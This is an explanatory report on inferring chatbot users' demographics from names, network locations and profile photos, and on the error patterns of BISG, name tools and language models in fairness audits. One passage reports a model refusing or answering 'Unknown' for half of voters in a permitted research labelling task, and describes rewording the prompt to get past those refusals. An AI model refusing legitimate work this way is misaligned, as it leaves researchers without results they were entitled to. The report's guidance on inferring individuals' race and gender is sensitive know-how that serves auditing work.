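# Estimating who uses a chatbot from names, images and usage, and auditing for disparate impact with the estimates

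## What an audit needs to know about users, and what a chatbot operator has

Demographic inference means predicting a person's group, such as gender, age or ethnicity, from other data about them. Researchers and regulators use it to compare groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. In 2013, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from their names and locations to look for racial disparities in car loans (described in Dong and Wang, 2026, *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*).

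Similarly, most operators of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do not ask users for their gender or ethnicity. They hold usage traces, which are any records created by someone's use of the service, such as an account name, a network address or the messages themselves. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot works worse for women than for men has to infer gender from those traces. Data that stand in for group membership, such as a surname used to estimate ethnicity, are called a proxy.

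### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A system has a disparate impact when it applies the same rule to everyone and some groups still come out worse. For example, a minimum height for a job excludes more women than men, whether or not the employer intends it to. A disparate-impact audit checks for this pattern.

Disparate impact is a concept from US employment law, as is the usual rule of thumb for detecting it. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from the EEOC (1978), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a chatbot completes the task for 60% of users in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the rule flags the gap. A rate of 64% in the first group would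 have just passed.

Under the EEOC's guidance, a gap below the rule's threshold can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a gap above it may not count if the numbers are small. With ten users in each group, rates of 60% and 80% differ by only two people, and the standard error of the gap is about 20 percentage points, as large as the gap. With 1,000 users in each group, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

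The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures, which matters for chatbots because many of their failures are rare. Success rates of 97% and 99% give a ratio of 0.98, which passes easily, but the corresponding failure rates are 3% and 1%, so the chatbot fails one group three times as often. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting both rates instead of the ratio alone.

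Under the guidelines, an employer can still defend a selection procedure with a flagged gap by validating it, which means showing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) likewise asks whether AI tools that screen job applicants measure what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the EEOC, and the agency has since reversed its position.

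The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) was official guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for adverse impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the Civil Rights Act, including the 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines went to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027. The statute has not changed, and Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told the human-resources association SHRM that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

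This dispute matters less for most chatbot audits, because the guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions, not explaining a tax form or debugging a script. Auditors of such chatbots use the guidelines' arithmetic but have to decide for themselves which outcome to measure.

An audit could compare groups on several outcomes. Refusals are the easiest to count because they appear in the logs, though some refusals are correct. Counting factual errors requires a reference answer for each question. The operator often can't see whether a task succeeded, such as whether the code ran or the landlord accepted the letter, because that happens outside the chat. Measuring the quality of advice requires a human or machine grader and a scale. The four-fifths rule is designed for yes-or-no outcomes and works poorly with these scores, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. Average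 scores of 3.2 and 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 give a ratio of 0.8, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the averages would be 2.2 and 3.0 and the ratio would be 0.73. The difference in averages is 0.8 points on both scales, which is one reason to use differences instead.

### The user mix and the disparity

An auditor can estimate two different quantities from inferred groups. The user mix is the share of users who belong to each group, and the disparity is the difference in average outcome between two groups. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) finds that users with typically feminine names account for over half of usage. This is close to a user mix figure, though a share of usage is not quite a share of users.

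An audit has to measure the difference in outcomes between groups, and even exact figures for each group's share of users aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, half are men, and the chatbot succeeds for 70% of users overall. It could be succeeding for 70% of each group, for 60% of women and 80% of men, or for 80% of women and 60% of men. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to link each user's group to that user's outcome.

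*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes this point about audits of real people in general. A headcount can't answer two of the guide's sample questions, which are whether a plagiarism detector more often wrongly flags students who speak English as a second language, and whether a face-recognition check locks out more Black users.

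The mix of users is still useful because it shows whether a group is large enough for a meaningful comparison. It can also be a sign that the outcome data leave people out. If a chatbot serves a group so badly that most of its members leave, those who stay may be the ones it serves well, and the measured disparity will look small.

### Self-reported and perceived group

A person's "group" can mean their self-reported group, which they state when asked, or their perceived group, which others, including a model, would assign from a name, a face or a piece of writing. The two usually agree, but they differ for a nonbinary user named Maria, whose perceived group is "woman". Most name-based methods have no nonbinary category.

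Whether an audit should use perceived or self-identified race or gender depends on how the harm would occur. Other scholars have argued that perceived race is what matters in racial profiling, because officers act on what they see, while public health statistics call for self-identified race. Dong and Wang extend this argument to gender.

Both kinds of harm can occur in a chatbot. If a model gives simpler financial advice when the account name reads as feminine, it is reacting to perceived gender, and the nonbinary Maria gets the simpler advice too. If a model answers questions about menopause or gender transition poorly, it harms the users who have those questions, whatever their names suggest, and an audit by perceived group will show the disparity less clearly. Bogen advises practitioners to keep perceived and actual characteristics clearly apart. In practice, this mostly means labelling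 a group "users with typically feminine names", which describes the data, rather than "women", which is a claim about the people.

### The traces an operator holds

Privacy policies are the best public inventory of the data a chatbot operator could use to estimate who its users are. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, plus a profile picture and username on some services. OpenAI also collects prompts, files, images, audio and video, and automatically receives the user's IP address, time zone, country, browser and device type. It gets precise location and the phone's address book only from users who choose to share them. Its European policy lists the same account information. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* similarly covers name, email address and phone number at sign-up,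 payment information from those who buy something, and the inputs and outputs of chats.

This is potentially a lot of data, but much of it is missing for any given user or is whatever the user chose to enter.

| Usage trace | When the operator has it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | The user opens an account | It can be a nickname, initials or an invention |
| E-mail address | The user opens an account | Many addresses contain no personal name |
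| Network location | The user sends any request | It is coarse, and often reflects the network and not the person |
| Language | The user writes a message | Many people write in a second language |
| Stated age | The user gives a date of birth | The user can enter a false one |
| Payment data | The user buys something | A parent, partner or employer may be paying |
| Images | The user uploads them | They may show someone else, or nobody |
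| Voice | The user speaks to the chatbot | Several people may share an account |
| Messages | The user writes anything at all | They may concern another person, and the user can delete them |

OpenAI's usage statistics, published as Signals, have several of these limits. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which covers data to the end of 2025, warns that location data may be inaccurate for mobile networks, proxies and VPNs (services that route a user's traffic through another place). The company's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user the language that appears in the largest share of their messages, so a bilingual user is counted under only one language. The age figures cover only users who reported an age.

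Operators also differ in what user data they can access. Some services let people chat without logging in, which leaves no account name. OpenAI's consumer policy does not apply to content it processes for business customers, such as companies that build their own chatbots on its models. In that case, the company running the chatbot may know a user's name while the company running the model sees only text. An audit has to start from the data its own operator holds.

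Stated age is the only trace in the table that directly records which group a user belongs to. OpenAI states in *Signals individual data* (2026) that it does not collect users' gender, and it reports on typically masculine and feminine first names instead.

Some operators may prefer not to ask users for demographic information because they don't want to hold it. Users may also be reluctant to give it, and Dong and Wang cite privacy worries, especially about large institutions that people may not trust. The users who answer an optional question aren't a random sample, and the resulting bias can be worst where the audit matters most. For instance, people who expect discrimination over their sexual orientation have good reason not to disclose it.

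In some fields the law also limits the collection of demographic data. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting it, to prevent them from using it to discriminate, but this also left lenders without the data to audit their own decisions. France does not collect racial statistics, as part of a policy of race-blindness. Under the 1978 guidelines, by contrast, US employers should keep records of a selection procedure's impact by sex, race and ethnic group, and in some circumstances the agencies could hold missing records against them. Separate legal limits apply to inferring a group that the user never stated.

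An operator could also ask only some of its users which groups they belong to. According to ThePrint, Anthropic's policy now allows it to collect people's responses to its research surveys and combine them with their account data. If such a survey included a question about gender or ethnicity, Anthropic would have self-reported groups for a small set of users, linked to their account data.

### From a probability to a group

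Most inference methods produce a probability that a user belongs to a group, rather than a definite group. If a table of first names shows that 90% of people with a certain name are women, the method gives every user with that name a 0.90 probability of being a woman. That figure may not hold for the chatbot's users, since the table describes whichever population its compilers counted.

Analysts commonly turn probabilities into groups with a threshold rule, which assigns a person to a group only if the probability passes a cut-off. Suppose six of ten users say they are women and the other four say they are men. Suppose also that a name-based method estimates each user's probability of being a woman as 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 for the six women, and 0.70, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 for the four men.

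A cut-off of 0.5 assigns everyone to a group. It classifies five of the six women and three of the four men correctly, but it labels the sixth woman, at 0.20, a man and the fourth man, at 0.70, a woman. A stricter analyst might require a probability of at least 0.9 for either group, classifying people as women at 0.9 or above and as men at 0.1 or below. This leaves four people unclassified.

A confusion matrix sets out such results, with a row for each true group and a column for each assigned one. Here are both versions:

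| Cut-off | Self-reported group | Assigned "woman" | Assigned "man" | Unclassified | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Women (6) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| 0.5 | Men (4) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.9 | Women (6) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | Men (4) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Recall, in the last column, is the share of a group's true members whom the method assigns to that group. It can differ a lot between groups, and a single accuracy figure for the whole method doesn't show those differences. At the lower cut-off, the method is right about eight people in ten overall, but it does worse on the men.

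The lower cut-off misclassifies two people, but the errors happen to cancel, so it still gives the correct mix of six "women" and four "men". The higher cut-off misclassifies nobody but drops four of the ten users. Women make up 67% of the remaining six, compared with 60% of all ten, so avoiding individual errors has made the estimate of the mix worse. OpenAI similarly excludes messages from users whose names are neither typically masculine nor typically feminine, so its published shares describe only the users whose names it could classify.

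Filling in the rows of the example's matrix also requires the self-reported group of all ten people, which an operator usually lacks. Without a validation sample (a set of users whose self-reported group the auditor knows), the operator can count how many users the method classifies as women and how many it leaves out, but cannot compute recall.

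## Inferring gender and ethnicity from names

*Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users* (Mislove, Lehmann and colleagues, 2011) estimated the gender and ethnicity of Twitter users from their account names. It covered about 3.3 million accounts whose owners gave a US location. The profiles didn't list gender or ethnicity, but they usually included a name.

For gender, they took the most popular baby names in US Social Security records from 1900 to 2009 and dropped any name that was less than 95% predictive of one sex. They dropped Avery, for example, because only 56.8% of babies with that name were boys. This left 5,836 names. The first word of the account name matched the list for 64.2% of users, and 71.8% of those users had a male name. The other 35.8% of users had no inferred gender.

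Ethnicity was harder to infer from names than gender. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial mix of people with each common surname. People named Myers, for instance, were 86% White and 9.7% Black. Most users had a surname on the list, but only 18.5% had one that indicated a single group with more than 95% certainty. Mislove and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities for each county and only compared counties with each other, rather than labeling individuals by ethnicity.

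OpenAI's gender statistics use much the same approach. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, typically feminine names rose from 37% of the classifiable names in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. According to Quartz, the study excluded ambiguous names and names missing from the reference datasets. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cautioned that the method can indicate broad trends but isn't a scientifically accurate measure of usage by gender.

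### From a table of names to a label

Most name-based tools take their probabilities from a reference table that counts how many people in each group have a given name. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of a table in which 77% of the people named Leslie are women. A tool that labels every Leslie a woman would be wrong about 23% of them, and a bigger table wouldn't help, because the name alone doesn't show which Leslies are women.

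Tools that look up a name's gender in a table differ mainly in which table they use. The R package gender uses US Social Security records, while the commercial service Genderize.io uses over a billion name records from online sources in many countries. A lookup can't classify a name that isn't in its table, so some newer tools learn spelling patterns instead, such as that English names ending in "a" tend to be women's names. *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* (2025) cites accuracies above 90% for such models on large sets of American, Brazilian and Bangladeshi names.

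A mismatch between the people in the table and a chatbot's users can even reverse a label. Suppose the table covers equal numbers of women and men and gives a 0.77 probability that a Leslie is a woman, which is odds of about 3.3 to 1. OpenAI estimated that as many as 80% of ChatGPT's users in its first weeks were male. With four men for every woman, the odds fall to a quarter of their former value, about 0.84 to 1, and the probability drops to 0.46, so the best guess for a Leslie becomes "man". This assumes that the name is as common among female users as among women in the table, and likewise for men.

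Lockhart and colleagues describe the same problem within one profession. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Even a table built from all the association's members would probably underestimate the number of women in the first section and overestimate it in the second.

### BISG and the value of an address

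Surnames alone separate Black and White Americans poorly, so health researchers who studied racial disparities combined them with addresses. The result was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which US regulators later adopted for fair-lending cases. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

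P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, usually taken from the Census. P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in area g. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups r′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White, and a neighbourhood holds 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share gives 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00012 for Black and 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007 for White. The probability that a person with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is therefore 0.00012 / 0.00019 = 0.63.

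This can happen even if the neighbourhood isn't mostly Black. Here, a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the neighbourhood, so if the country has five times as many White residents as Black ones, the neighbourhood still has slightly more White residents. The surname figure already reflects the sizes of the two groups, so the formula combines it with only this fourfold difference.

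An extension, BIFSG, adds the first name by multiplying each term by P(f | r), the share of group r that has first name f. If 0.2% of Black residents and 0.1% of White residents have the person's first name, the probability that the person is Black rises from 0.63 to 0.77.

Multiplying these terms is valid only if surname and area are independent within each group, meaning that once a person's group is known, the surname gives no further information about where the person lives. BIFSG requires the same of first names. Xin and colleagues call the assumption quite strong and often implausible, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Immigration can also violate it. For example, Hispanic residents may mostly have surnames of Mexican origin in one county and of Cuban origin in another.

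A chatbot operator has a more basic problem, because it usually has a user's network location and not their home address. Suppose the location identifies only a large region, which holds 2% of all Black residents and 2% of all White residents. The two location terms cancel, so the probability that the person in the example is Black returns to 0.3. If the region holds 2% of Black residents and 1.5% of White residents, the probability rises only to 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5, the chatbot operator would classify this person as White, while a lender with their street address would classify them as Black.

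Pipal, Wack and Vogel (*Who Gets Counted?*, 2026) measured how much location improves predictions of race from surnames. They sampled 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters from the North Carolina voter file, which records voters' self-reported race. With surnames alone, a standard BISG program labelled 63.5% of them correctly. Adding the voter's county raised this to 70.7%, and adding the census tract, an area of a few thousand people, raised it to 74.1%.

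Black voters accounted for much of the difference. Using surnames alone, the program labelled 16.7% of them correctly and 82.0% as White. Adding tracts raised the share labelled correctly to 62.8%. An operator that ran BISG on surnames and coarse network locations would probably get a share closer to 16.7% and label most of its Black users in the US as White.

The Census table also leaves out surnames held by fewer than 100 people. BISG gives people with these surnames the racial mix of their area. If the operator doesn't know the area either, these people all get roughly the national average.

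### Language models as name classifiers

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models can infer ethnicity from names without any table. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models a voter's name and county and asked them to pick one category from a list. The test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with each sample split equally among four groups. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right for 83.8% of voters in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. BISG, using surname and county, was right for 68.2% and 68.9%.

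The gap in recall was largest for Black and Asian voters:

| State | Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| Florida | BISG | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% |
| North Carolina | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| North Carolina | BISG | 85.0% | 53.1% | 77.0% | 60.5% |

This comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because it used first names and BISG didn't. When Dasanaike gave Gemini only the surname and county, its accuracy fell to 76.0% in Florida and 74.3% in North Carolina. So first names explain about half of its lead over BISG in Florida and somewhat more than half in North Carolina.

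The results without location are more interesting for chatbot operators. Given only the full name, Gemini was still right for 82.8% and 82.3% of voters, only about one percentage point lower than with location. But in a separate test on 1,000 local elected officials, removing the city cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.4% to 81.4%.

 The cost of losing the location seems to depend on whose names the model sees.

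Accuracy also varied with the model and the prompt. The smallest model tested, GLM-4.7-Flash, reached 62.3% in Florida, less than BISG. On a Florida subsample, six wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 75.7% and 81.3%.

Unlike BISG, a language model can use categories that the US Census doesn't have. Dasanaike tested this on Lebanese voters, whose registration records include their religious sect. Gemini identified the sect correctly for 64.3% of voters, ranging from 97.4% for Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are very distinctive, to 12.2% for Roman Catholics. In India, it correctly distinguished Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of parliament in 129 of 130 cases. On a harder task with four caste categories, its accuracy was 74.0% on land records from Bihar and 57.0% on village council heads from Rajasthan, where names carry fewer caste markers.

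Pipal and colleagues found a problem that accuracy figures can hide, which is that some models decline to answer. They compared three language models with seven traditional tools, including pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files. Four of the tools show the pattern:

| Tool | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled | Black voters correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
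| BISG, surname and tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 16.8% |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest measured accuracy, but it labelled only half of the voters, and its advantage over pyethnicity came from skipping the hard names. It refused to label 21% of the voters and gave no usable category for another 29%, mostly by answering "Unknown". On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 89.3%. Pyethnicity's accuracy rose to 94.1% when Pipal and colleagues counted only the half of the voters for whom its predictions were most confident.

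Haiku left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters unclassified, compared with 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. It therefore identified no more of the Black voters than BISG did with surnames alone.

An auditor can change how often a model answers by rewording the request, but this can also make the labels less accurate. In a trial on 200 voters, telling Haiku that the labels were for aggregate research raised the share it labelled from 50% to 82%, but lowered its accuracy on the names it labelled from 80% to 61%. Asking about "ethnic or cultural background" produced almost no labels. Adding the voter's county made Haiku answer less often, perhaps because the request then looked more like a question about an identifiable person.

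The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled over 90% of voters, with accuracies of 78.6% and 73.5%. These results are for the versions that Pipal and colleagues queried, and companies can update or retire hosted models at any time. Auditors who rely on a hosted model should save their prompts and the raw answers, since they may not be able to repeat the run a year later.

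Language models also tend to fail on the same names as the older tools. On names that pyethnicity got wrong, the three models were right for only 11% to 21% of those they labelled. Combining methods still helped a little. Pipal and colleagues treated a model's answer, including a refusal, as one more piece of evidence in the BISG formula, and accuracy rose from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. This method requires a validation sample to estimate how often each model gives each answer for each group.

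### Name lists in place of frequency tables

BISG needs a table of how often each group has each surname, and few countries publish one. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with short lists of names typical of each group. In the paper's main test, a language model listed 1,000 surnames for each group.

The lists alone would make a poor classifier. The model's list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. List-powered BISG therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters, then uses geography to infer which groups have the names in each cluster.

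An embedding model first turns every name into a vector, so that similar names are close together. A classifier then scores every name, including those on none of the lists, by how much it resembles the names on each list. The method groups names with similar scores into clusters, then compares how common each cluster is in different places with the known ethnic mix of those places.

To see how the last step works without knowing any individual's group, suppose group A makes up 80% of one county and 30% of another, and group B makes up the rest. A cluster of names covers 42% of people in the first county and 22% in the second. If a is the share of group A with such names and b is the share of group B, then 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.42 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.22. The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, so these names are five times as common in group A as in group B. By Bayes' rule, a person in the second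 county with one of these names has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.22 = 0.68 of belonging to group A.

Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. It nearly matched standard BISG for White voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but did worse for Black and Asian voters and for Hispanic voters in North Carolina. The model's inaccurate surname lists explain part of the gap. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on its Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list built from Census data.

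The method would appeal to a chatbot operator mainly because it could work in countries without surname tables. But it learns from differences in ethnic mix between places, so the operator would need locations fine enough to capture those differences, and VPNs and mobile networks would blur them. A variant doesn't require knowing the ethnic mix of each place, but it assumes that nobody in one group has a name on another group's list, which is unlikely to hold for names like Lee that several groups share.

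### Whose names the tools misread

Lockhart and colleagues tested name tools against people's self-reported gender and race, whereas many evaluations compare the tool's guess with a human's guess. They emailed about 140,000 authors who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 of them (14%) took the survey. They then ran the authors' published names through four gender tools and four race tools.

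Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool, was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars it labelled, and it mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men. If it labelled 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men at those rates, a third of the people it labelled as men would be women. Pipal and colleagues, citing the same survey, put the error rate for Chinese women at 43% to 76% across tools, with Genderize.io the lowest.

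The tool misclassified every non-binary scholar because its only labels are male and female. It misclassified 57% of transgender scholars, and 92% of those it misclassified were also non-binary. Its error rates were also much higher for Vietnamese scholars, and to a lesser extent Korean scholars, than for Indian or Japanese scholars, so a single error rate for "Asian" users would be misleading. Among scholars who had changed their first name, the tool misclassified 9% of women and 1% of men.

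For race, the best tool was predictrace, which misclassified 14% of scholars overall. Its error rate was below 10% for White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% for those who were Black, Middle Eastern or North African, Filipino, or who described themselves as "other". The overall error rate is low mainly because about 13,500 of the scholars were White. Lockhart and colleagues also scored the tools generously, counting an answer as correct if any of the tool's labels matched any of the labels the person chose.

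A name can indicate a person's ethnicity but not their gender. The name-inference tools usually recognised Chinese scholars' ethnicity but often got the women's gender wrong. An auditor comparing Chinese women with other users therefore can't rely on the low error rate for ethnicity.

Discarding uncertain names doesn't remove the large differences between groups, which persisted when Lockhart and colleagues repeated the gender analysis with a 99% cut-off. Their sample isn't representative of chatbot users, or even of all scholars, and they expect overall error rates to vary between populations. They think the rates for specific groups, such as Chinese women, are more likely to carry over.

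More recent tests of gender tools found similar differences:

- *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) ran names through Genderize.io and a competitor, Namsor. The two disagreed on 13.16% of Persian names but only 3.48% of English ones.
- *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* cites accuracies above 98% for commercial tools on German names, falling below 82% for some East Asian countries.
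- *The Legibility Gap* (2026) found that three gender tools classified Western names with high confidence and recognised Eastern names much less often.

Language models still don't reliably infer gender from Chinese names, although they leave more names unlabelled than Genderize.io does. Pipal and colleagues tested 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, and deliberately included many ambiguous ones. Genderize.io labelled 79.3% of the names, and 70.4% of those labels matched the gender of most people with the name. Gemini labelled 28.4%, and 87.7% of its labels matched. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the names. On the most ambiguous names, every tool was right about only 51% to 52% of individuals, and even a perfect tool would have been right about only 55.5%.

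### Where the errors come from

Chinese names lose information when written in Latin letters. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟, a masculine name, and 张薇, a feminine one. Both become "Zhang Wei", and no tool can recover the difference from that spelling. The journal database they used stores names only in basic Latin letters. A chatbot operator may lose less information, because some users will enter their names in Chinese characters, and tools exist that infer gender from those.

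Black and White Americans share many surnames as a result of slavery. Since there are many more White Americans, most people with a typical shared surname are White, and a tool that picks the more likely group labels everyone with that surname White. This is why BISG with surnames alone misses so many Black voters. Adding location creates a different bias. Dasanaike cites earlier work showing that BISG is most likely to misclassify members of racial minorities as White if they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. The members of a group whom the tool identifies correctly may therefore be poorer than the group as a whole, which matters when an audit compares their outcomes.

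Some names are used mostly for women in one country and mostly for men in another. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. A tool can account for this if it is given the user's country, which a chatbot operator can get from the network address. But an Italian man named Andrea who lives in Boston will have an American address, so the tool would probably label him a woman. Narrowing the table of names to one country also leaves fewer names in it. When Pipal and colleagues set Genderize.io to China, its accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the share of names it labelled fell from 79% to 50%.

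Reference tables also underrepresent some groups. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, examined how to infer the race of US scientific authors. Their table of first names, drawn from mortgage applications, was 82.6% White and 4.2% Black, compared with 66.1% and 12.4% in the Census surname data. Without a correction, almost any first name would seem more likely to belong to a White person than it is, so Kozlowski and colleagues reweighted the mortgage table to match the Census.

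They also studied what happens when an analyst keeps only names for which one group's share is above a cut-off. In the Census data, 94.1% of people named Rodriguez are Hispanic and 91.6% of people named Washington are Black, so both names pass a 90% cut-off. People named Lee are 43.8% Asian, 37.3% White and 16.9% Black, so the analyst drops all of them.

Assigning a label only when its probability passes a cut-off can distort the estimates, because some groups have a larger share of distinctive names than others. Using surnames, Kozlowski and colleagues found too many White authors and too few Black authors at every cut-off they tried. Hispanic authors were overrepresented at cut-offs from 65% to 92% and underrepresented above that. Asian authors were heavily overrepresented between 90% and 96%, then abruptly underrepresented at higher cut-offs. A small change in the cut-off can therefore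 change which groups appear underrepresented. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend keeping the full set of probabilities for each person instead of assigning a label.

### What changes with account names

Most of these tests used names from voter rolls or journal articles, where people generally give their real names. Names on chatbot accounts are likely to be messier, so the accuracy figures above are probably too high for chatbot users.

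Many account names are incomplete. *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010) found that only 36.46% of the Twitter users in its sample had first and last names that both appeared in Census lists. When a user enters only a first name, BISG has no surname to use. Missing surnames are a problem for language models too. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, Haiku labelled 53.8% of voters from their full names but only 9.9% from their first names.

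Initials remove almost all information about gender, and some people use them for that reason. Nicknames can be worse, because they may produce a wrong label with high confidence. Baby-name tables record the names parents chose rather than the names people go by. Most babies registered as Alex are boys, so a woman named Alexandra who signs up as Alex will probably get the label "man".

A pseudonym or an organisation's name can match an entry in a name table by accident. The Twitter method used the first word of the account name, so it would classify an account called "Grace Church Choir" as a woman's. McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths (2015) point out that accounts run by organisations have no gender or age to infer, and that removing them reduces noise. A chatbot account with a name like "Front Desk" is easy to spot, but it is harder to spot an account that a small firm opened in its founder's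 name.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared a gender-inference tool, genderComputer, with human judgements of 440 user names from the programming forum Stack Overflow. People disagreed with the tool on 18 of the 44 names it had labelled female, and a closer check found that the tool was right on 9 of them. Of 17 names that the tool did not label, people judged 14 to be male and 3 female. They may have spotted clues that the tool missed, or they may have assumed that an unknown programmer was a man. Without self-reports, there is no way to tell, so human judgement is a weak standard for checking ambiguous account names.

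Men and women may also differ in how often they give a recognisable name. Mislove and colleagues noted that if women were less likely than men to reveal their names, Twitter would look more male than it was. Chatbot users have less reason to hide their names, since other users don't see them, but they also have little reason to give their real names if the chatbot works just as well without them.

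When people share an account, even a correct inference about the account holder can be wrong about the person typing. Suppose a woman named Maria opens an account that her husband and teenage son also use. A name-based method counts all of their conversations under "typically feminine name". If the son sends most of the messages, the account's data in an audit of how well the chatbot serves women will mostly reflect how well it serves him.

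## Inferring demographics from profile photos and other images

A profile photo may show what an account's owner looks like even when the account name is a nickname or a set of initials. In *#greysanatomy versus #yankees*, An and Weber (2016) used profile photos to estimate the gender, age and race of 377,410 Twitter users in New York. They sent the photos to Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, because it gave all three labels at once and worked regardless of the user's language.

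In most photo-based studies, software looks for a face in each account's picture, and the researchers usually discard accounts whose picture has no face or more than one. The software then predicts the gender, age or ethnicity of each remaining face, and the researchers assign that prediction to the account.

### Losing accounts along the way

In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, Jung, An and colleagues (2017) ran the face-detection software Face++ on 10,309 Twitter profile pictures. It found at least one face in 34.6% of them and exactly one in 30.8%, or 3,177 pictures. By the time the researchers checked these 3,177 by hand, 775 of the users had changed their picture. Of the other 2,402 pictures, 85% showed a single person who could plausibly be the account's owner. The rest were group photos in which Face++ had found only one face (180), characters such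 as Superman (121), and memes or celebrities (62). If the changed pictures were similar, about 26% of all the accounts had a single detected face that was probably the owner's.

Face++ also missed many real faces. Jung and colleagues checked 2,488 of the pictures in which it had found no face, and 28% of these pictures probably did show the owner. Many of these owners had half their face hidden, wore glasses or sunglasses, or appeared very small in the picture. If the same share holds for the full set, Face++ missed about 1,900 owners and found about 2,700. The missed owners may not be a random sample. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, for example, so missing people with glasses would make the users look younger than they are.

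Other studies also lost most of their accounts. Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto (2017), in *White, Man, and Highly Followed*, discarded 68.7% of 6.3 million US Twitter users because they had no picture or had changed it within a few months. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018) applied the method to Gab, a social network with little moderation, where fewer than half of users had a link to a profile picture.

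| Study | Accounts | Accounts with a usable face | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and Weber, active New York Twitter users | 767,300 | 377,410 | 49% |
| Jung and colleagues, Twitter users who interacted with a media company | 10,309 | 3,177 | 31% |
| Messias and colleagues, US Twitter users | 6,286,477 | 1,670,863 | 27% |
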